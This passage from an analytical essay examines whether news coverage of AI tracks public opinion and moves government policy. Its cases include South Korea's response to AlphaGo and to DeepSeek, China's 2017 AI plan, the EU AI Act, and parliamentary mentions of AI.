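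Finally, journalists may be following opinion. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported on a Pew survey. Its headline put Americans first, although its text noted that Italy had matched the American figure and that Australia, Brazil and Greece were within three points. Stories like this also distort the comparison between coverage and opinion, because any analysis of American coverage would count this one as worried, although it only reported that Americans were worried. Every widely reported poll therefore moves the measured tone of the news a little closer to public opinion.

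### Telling the explanations apart

More country-by-country comparisons won't help much, because rich countries tend to have more AI news, more office jobs and more AI users. Even 37 countries, let alone 25, are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

Researchers could easily test the effect of frames by showing randomly chosen readers the invented exam story about the Chinese model Lumen under one of its three headlines (the lost national lead, the unchecked advice, the doctor for village clinics), then asking Pew's question. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift in concern from 35 to 40 percent, they would need about 1,470 people per headline. They should ask again two weeks later, because an effect that disappears in a few days can't explain differences between countries that last for years. Running the same experiment in Seoul, São Paulo and Chicago would also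 show whether the same headline worries people equally in each city.

Pew may already have the data for another test. Its interviews outside the United States began on 8 January 2025, and DeepSeek became general news on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares crashed. In any country with enough interviews before and after that date, a jump in concern or awareness would suggest that the coverage caused it, since incomes and governments didn't change in those few days. The researchers would have to check that the people interviewed before and after were similar.

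A change of government could test the trust explanation. In 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. Pew found that supporters of the governing party are more trusting in most countries, so these figures would probably reverse under a Democratic president. If low trust in government makes people more worried about AI, Republicans should then become more worried and Democrats less, even if both groups keep reading the same newspapers.

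To find out whether coverage follows public opinion or the reverse, researchers need monthly figures for the tone of coverage and for public concern in one country over several years. They would first have to exclude stories about the polls themselves, and could then check whether worried coverage increases before or after public worry does. Chen, Chen and Lu ran this kind of test on Chinese posts but measured only their volume, and nobody seems to have done the same with tone and survey answers.

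## Whether coverage moves governments

Governments can react to news that leaves public opinion unchanged, because ministers follow the news closely and worry about how voters will respond. The two most common examples come from the game of Go. South Korea announced a trillion-won AI programme two days after Lee Sedol's last game, and China published a national AI plan within two months of Ke Jie's defeat. Both governments had started work earlier than popular accounts suggest, and the Korean programme added much less new money than the trillion won announced.

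### What would count as evidence

The order of events is the easiest evidence to check but the least conclusive. A plan that follows a burst of coverage may date from a year earlier, so a researcher has to look for earlier drafts and programmes and work out how much the new plan added. Officials' accounts help, but a minister who wants money has good reason to say that the plan was prompted by an event the public has just watched on television.

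Governments could also be responding to an event itself rather than to its coverage. Officials in Seoul could watch AlphaGo play and ask engineers what it meant. To show that newspapers mattered, one would want a case in which the same event received different coverage.

Political scientists disagree about how much coverage matters in general. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, compared 19 studies of whether the media set politicians' priorities. Almost half found a strong influence, four found hardly any, and the rest fell in between. Walgrave and Van Aelst think the results differ largely because the researchers measured different things. The studies that found strong effects measured talk, such as presidents' speeches and press briefings. Studies of laws and spending found much weaker effects, and Walgrave and Van Aelst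 describe state budgets as slow to change. More than thirty further studies appeared between 2005 and 2015, according to *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*.

Walgrave and Van Aelst argue that politicians react to news mainly because they take it as a sign of what the public wants. AI coverage could therefore still affect governments even though it matches polls only loosely, as long as politicians believe it reflects public opinion. Politicians also gain most by reacting while the coverage lasts, and they can make a statement faster than they can pass a law.

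The theory therefore predicts that parliaments will respond to coverage quickly by talking about the issue, but that governments will be slow to act because they have to find money and agreement. Only strong presidents, who need few people's consent, should act quickly. Coverage should also matter more when an issue is new and politicians have no settled position, which describes AI in 2016 well. Walgrave and Van Aelst call the theory preliminary, and most of the studies behind it are American.

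### South Korea in 2016

Nature's headline put the 1 trillion won fund at $860 million. *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, a GovInsider article based on the Yonhap news agency, used a slightly different exchange rate. Nature also quoted President Park Geun-hye, who said South Koreans were lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught them the importance of AI before it was too late. *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, by two World Bank staff members, described the strategy as a response to soaring public attention.

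The sequence looks different with the earlier and later steps included.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Exobrain, a ten-year language and knowledge project, begins |
| 2014 | DeepView, a ten-year image and video project, begins |
| January 2016 | The science ministry announces a project for a brain-like AI chip |
| 9 to 15 March 2016 | AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol |
| 17 March 2016 | The government announces 1 trillion won for AI by 2020 |
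| 10 August 2016 | It adds AI to its national strategic projects, with a budget of 768 billion won |
| October 2016 | The new private research institute opens |
| 27 December 2016 | The government publishes its master plan for an "intelligent information society" |

The best evidence of the earlier plans is *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Byung Woon Kim of the state electronics institute ETRI. Kim submitted it on 15 February and the journal accepted it two days before the first game, so he could not have adjusted it afterwards. He described Exobrain and DeepView, and put the science ministry's 2015 AI budget at 38 billion won. He complained that the average project got under 200 million won, that officials wanted quick results, and that nobody was in overall charge. He asked for an AI control tower in the president's office. A month later Park announced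 a new council to overhaul research and development.

The match does seem to have hurried the ministry. On 14 March, China News Service's *AlphaGo获胜影响大 韩新设专门小组总管人工智能* (2016) ("AlphaGo win has big impact: South Korea sets up special team for AI") cited Korean reports that the ministry had created a five-person AI team because AlphaGo had won three games in a row. That can't be quite right, since the team had started work the previous week and AlphaGo won its third game only on Saturday, 12 March. But the article also said the ministry would release its major AI plan in April. The government announced its strategy on 17 March, which suggests that the match brought it forward by a few weeks.

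The rest of the programme didn't move any faster. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published two days before the announcement, reported that the private research institute was due to open in the first half of the year. It opened in October, according to a chronology from the Korean software policy institute SPRi. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* reported that six companies, including Samsung and Hyundai Motor, were to put in about 3 billion won each. Their combined contribution would be under 2 percent of the government's headline sum.

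Most of the trillion won wasn't new either. Lee Dong-wook, of the state institute that evaluates research spending, calculated in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구* (2016) ("A study on setting investment priorities in intelligent information") that the government was already spending 135 billion won on AI in 2016 and, on existing trends, would have spent a total of about 744 billion by 2020. That leaves roughly 260 billion won of new money, or some 50 billion a year.

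This estimate depends on what counts as AI. More than a third of Lee's 2016 total went to brain science. Kim's narrower count of 38 billion won a year would give a five-year baseline of 190 billion, and four fifths of the trillion would look new. Lee's wider count is probably closer to what the government meant, because it covers all ministries. By that count, machine learning received 2.9 billion won in 2016. It was the method behind AlphaGo, and the experts Lee surveyed ranked it the most important core technology.

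Lee also saw ministries and companies scrambling for the money, some by relabeling existing projects as AI. In May the government made the "intelligent information industry" part of its technology strategy, and ETNews listed early commercial use of language and visual intelligence, the subjects of Exobrain and DeepView, among the aims. This fits Maeng's view that the "AlphaGo shock" helped to expand discussions of AI that were already going on.

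Japan is a useful comparison because Go matters there too, but no Japanese champion had lost to AlphaGo. According to Kim, the Japanese government had been spending about $75 million a year on AI before 2016. New funding for a research centre was due to raise that to about $170 million in 2016, and ministries were already calling 2016 the first year of AI. Japan had planned this increase before the Seoul match, so South Korea might have done something similar without losing at Go.

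Park was a strong president, so under Walgrave and Van Aelst's theory we would expect her to act fast. But her quick response was mostly an announcement, and the institute and the master plan took until the end of the year. A parliamentary election due on 13 April also gave the government a reason to look decisive, whatever the newspapers printed.

Officials still find the match useful. When the science ministry launched a policy forum of 42 experts in 2026, it pointed out that this was the match's tenth anniversary year, and the ceremony opened with a retrospective video, Digital Today reported.

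### China's "Sputnik moment"

The best-known argument that AlphaGo spurred Chinese policy comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who later invested in Chinese AI companies. His book *AI Superpowers* (2018) called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment and noted how soon the government's AI plan followed. Like the American investors who called DeepSeek's R1 a Sputnik moment, Lee worked in an industry that benefits when a government thinks it is behind.

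The Chinese cabinet's New Generation AI Development Plan is dated 8 July 2017, six weeks after AlphaGo's last game in Wuzhen. It aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Officials can't have negotiated targets for three successive stages across the whole government in six weeks, and they had begun earlier. The premier, Li Keqiang, put AI in his annual report to parliament for the first time in March 2017, and the science minister said that month that a national AI plan was in preparation.

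The policy also predates AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol, though that win is a more plausible trigger because it left sixteen months for drafting. In March 2015, Baidu's head, Robin Li, asked at China's annual political meetings for a state-backed "China Brain" project covering self-driving cars, data analysis and robots for military and civilian use. Kim describes this as a company proposing research to the state. AI was in cabinet policy by July 2015 and then in the new five-year plan. In May 2016, two months after the Seoul match, the state planning commission and other agencies issued a three-year action plan for AI.

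Chinese officials also had American policy to respond to. SPRi's chronology lists three White House reports on AI between October and December 2016, including a research strategy with seven priorities, such as long-term investment, safety, shared data, technical standards and training specialists. China's 2017 plan covers many of the same topics. Its drafters may have borrowed from the American reports, or the overlap may only reflect subjects, such as standards, that any national AI plan would include. Either way, a government worried about American technology could learn more from these reports than from the result of a board game.

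AlphaGo may still have raised China's ambitions. Testing this would require checking whether drafts from before March 2016 already included the 2030 goal.

AlphaGo could have influenced the plan without news coverage playing a part. The authorities had blocked live coverage of the Wuzhen match, and the plan still came out. Walgrave and Van Aelst suggest that politicians rely on the news most where there are few opinion polls, but this assumes that editors are free to publish things politicians don't expect.

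### ChatGPT: rules already in draft

Chinese regulators issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, images, audio or video, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. Chinese coverage surged in February 2023, and China then moved quickly, releasing draft rules for generative AI services in April and interim rules in July. Regulators already had the staff, the terminology and part of the text for these rules, but ChatGPT probably determined their timing and main subject.

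The European Union also had a head start. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and member states were discussing how to treat general-purpose systems in 2022. Ministers adopted a common position with provisions on such systems on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further by adding duties for the makers of large models, and the final deal in December kept special rules for the most powerful ones. These changes are better evidence that coverage had an influence than the law's existence is, because negotiators made them after the launch. It is hard to say how much was due to headlines, because members of the parliament could try the chatbot themselves.

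Britain's AI safety summit and the news coverage that preceded it had a common source, because the heads of AI companies were warning ministers in private and the public through newspapers. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023, about a week after a warning about extinction from AI, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, made front pages. But he had met several of those executives in May, and the government had promised £100 million for a task force on large models in April.

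### DeepSeek: a reason in writing

South Korea's response to DeepSeek is better documented than its response to AlphaGo because officials gave the reason in writing. On 20 February 2025, 24 days after Nvidia's shares crashed, ministers submitted the National AI Committee's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025) ("Plan to strengthen national AI capacity by expanding computing infrastructure"). They wrote that the "DeepSeek sensation" had opened a new phase of competition and that the country needed money and policy support to seize the opportunity. They also estimated that Korean models were still more than a year behind American ones.

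The ministries then requested about 1.8 trillion won in extra AI spending, according to *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025) ("Follow-up measures to the plan to strengthen national AI capacity"), which they published in April. The request included 1.46 trillion won for 10,000 advanced AI chips by the end of the year. The chip funding alone is more than five times the new money that Lee Dong-wook found in the five-year programme of 2016.

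DeepSeek didn't start the policy, though. The government had announced plans for a national AI computing centre in September 2024, four months before R1. DeepSeek gave officials an argument for buying chips sooner, and "sensation" can refer to the public excitement as well as the model. Yet officials would have learned about the Nvidia crash and R1's test scores without newspapers.

A year later, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) ("Republic of Korea AI Action Plan") cited the American and Chinese AI action plans of July 2025 as background. The draft took about 100 meetings over three months, the kind of slow action that Walgrave and Van Aelst expect of governments.

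In the United States, Donald Trump responded quickly, making his "wake-up call" remark on the day of the crash. But he had ordered officials to write an AI action plan four days earlier, on 23 January, so the headlines about DeepSeek did not prompt the plan published in July.

Regulators acted faster than the theory predicts for anyone but a strong president. The Italian and South Korean data protection authorities restricted DeepSeek's app within weeks. Walgrave and Van Aelst expect coverage to move an agency more easily when an issue is clearly its responsibility, and these agencies needed no new law. The Italian authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. But coverage may not have prompted the restrictions, since the app's millions of users were reason enough to investigate it, and a sudden rise in downloads produces both news stories and complaints.

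### Talk in parliaments

An effect of coverage should be easiest to find in parliaments, since questions and speeches take little effort. Stanford's AI Index counts mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide. The 2024 edition reported a rise from 1,247 mentions in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 edition reported a further rise of 21 percent in 2024, to 1,889, starting from a lower 2023 count than the earlier edition gave.

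The second total is lower than the first because the 2025 edition also cut the figure for 2023 to 1,557. That revision lowered the 2023 total by more than a quarter, so the series is too unreliable for close comparison with news volume. The rise after ChatGPT was also much smaller than the sixfold rise Ryazanov and colleagues found in English-language news, although the two counts cover different countries and periods.

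Annual totals can't show whether news coverage or political attention increased first. Nobody seems to have compared parliamentary mentions of AI with news volume month by month, though the records exist. Britain, for example, publishes its debates in searchable form. A researcher could check whether members of parliament talked more about AI in the weeks after coverage increased, then repeat the test for bills and budgets. Walgrave and Van Aelst's theory predicts that coverage will be clearly linked to what members say but only weakly linked to bills and budgets.

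### When lawmakers supply the news

Governments also influence what newspapers cover. The European Commission set up an expert group on AI in 2018 and held a public consultation in 2020, in which civil society groups favoured strict rules and technology companies wanted lighter ones. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. Each stage gave reporters an event to write about.

For *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, María Dolores Meneses-Fernández and María Sonnia Chinea Rodríguez started from 306 pieces published by El País, El Mundo, El Español and elDiario.es between January 2020 and August 2024, then sorted passages by subject and tone. Risk was the most common subject, with 488 passages. Critical passages (1,094) slightly outnumbered positive ones (1,056), which often praised the law as a historic agreement. Only 49 passages were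 explanatory.

The newspapers did not simply repeat what EU officials said. Officials often talk about "digital sovereignty", meaning Europe's control over its own data and technology, but the newspapers mentioned it in only 40 passages. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez suspect the idea is too vague for reporters to turn into a story.

The newspapers gave rights groups different amounts of space. The left-wing elDiario.es quoted several digital rights groups at length, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and AlgorithmWatch. El País quoted EDRi, El Mundo mentioned groups such as Amnesty International but quoted them little, and El Español named no such groups. EDRi went from being "totally delighted" with one version of the law to "surprised and disappointed" with a later one, so even a newspaper that kept quoting it would have given readers changing views of the law.

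Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez conclude that the press favoured companies over activists. They counted 79 passages on corporate lobbying and 62 on digital activism, but this is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six if the two were equally common. Their stronger evidence is that lobbying had links to 34 other subjects in the coverage, and activism to only two. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft appeared throughout articles about the law, while activists appeared mostly in stories about rights.

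*European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tolepbergen, 2023), a master's thesis, compared 18 European Commission texts from 2018 to 2022 with 53 articles from the Financial Times, Politico, The Economist and Reuters. Journalists reported the Commission's arguments for regulation but gave more space to criticism of them. The thesis treated the Commission's framing as the cause and the media's as the effect, so it could not have detected influence in the other direction. Decision-makers in Brussels rated these four outlets most influential, so their coverage is well suited to testing whether criticisms published there later appeared in the Commission's own texts.
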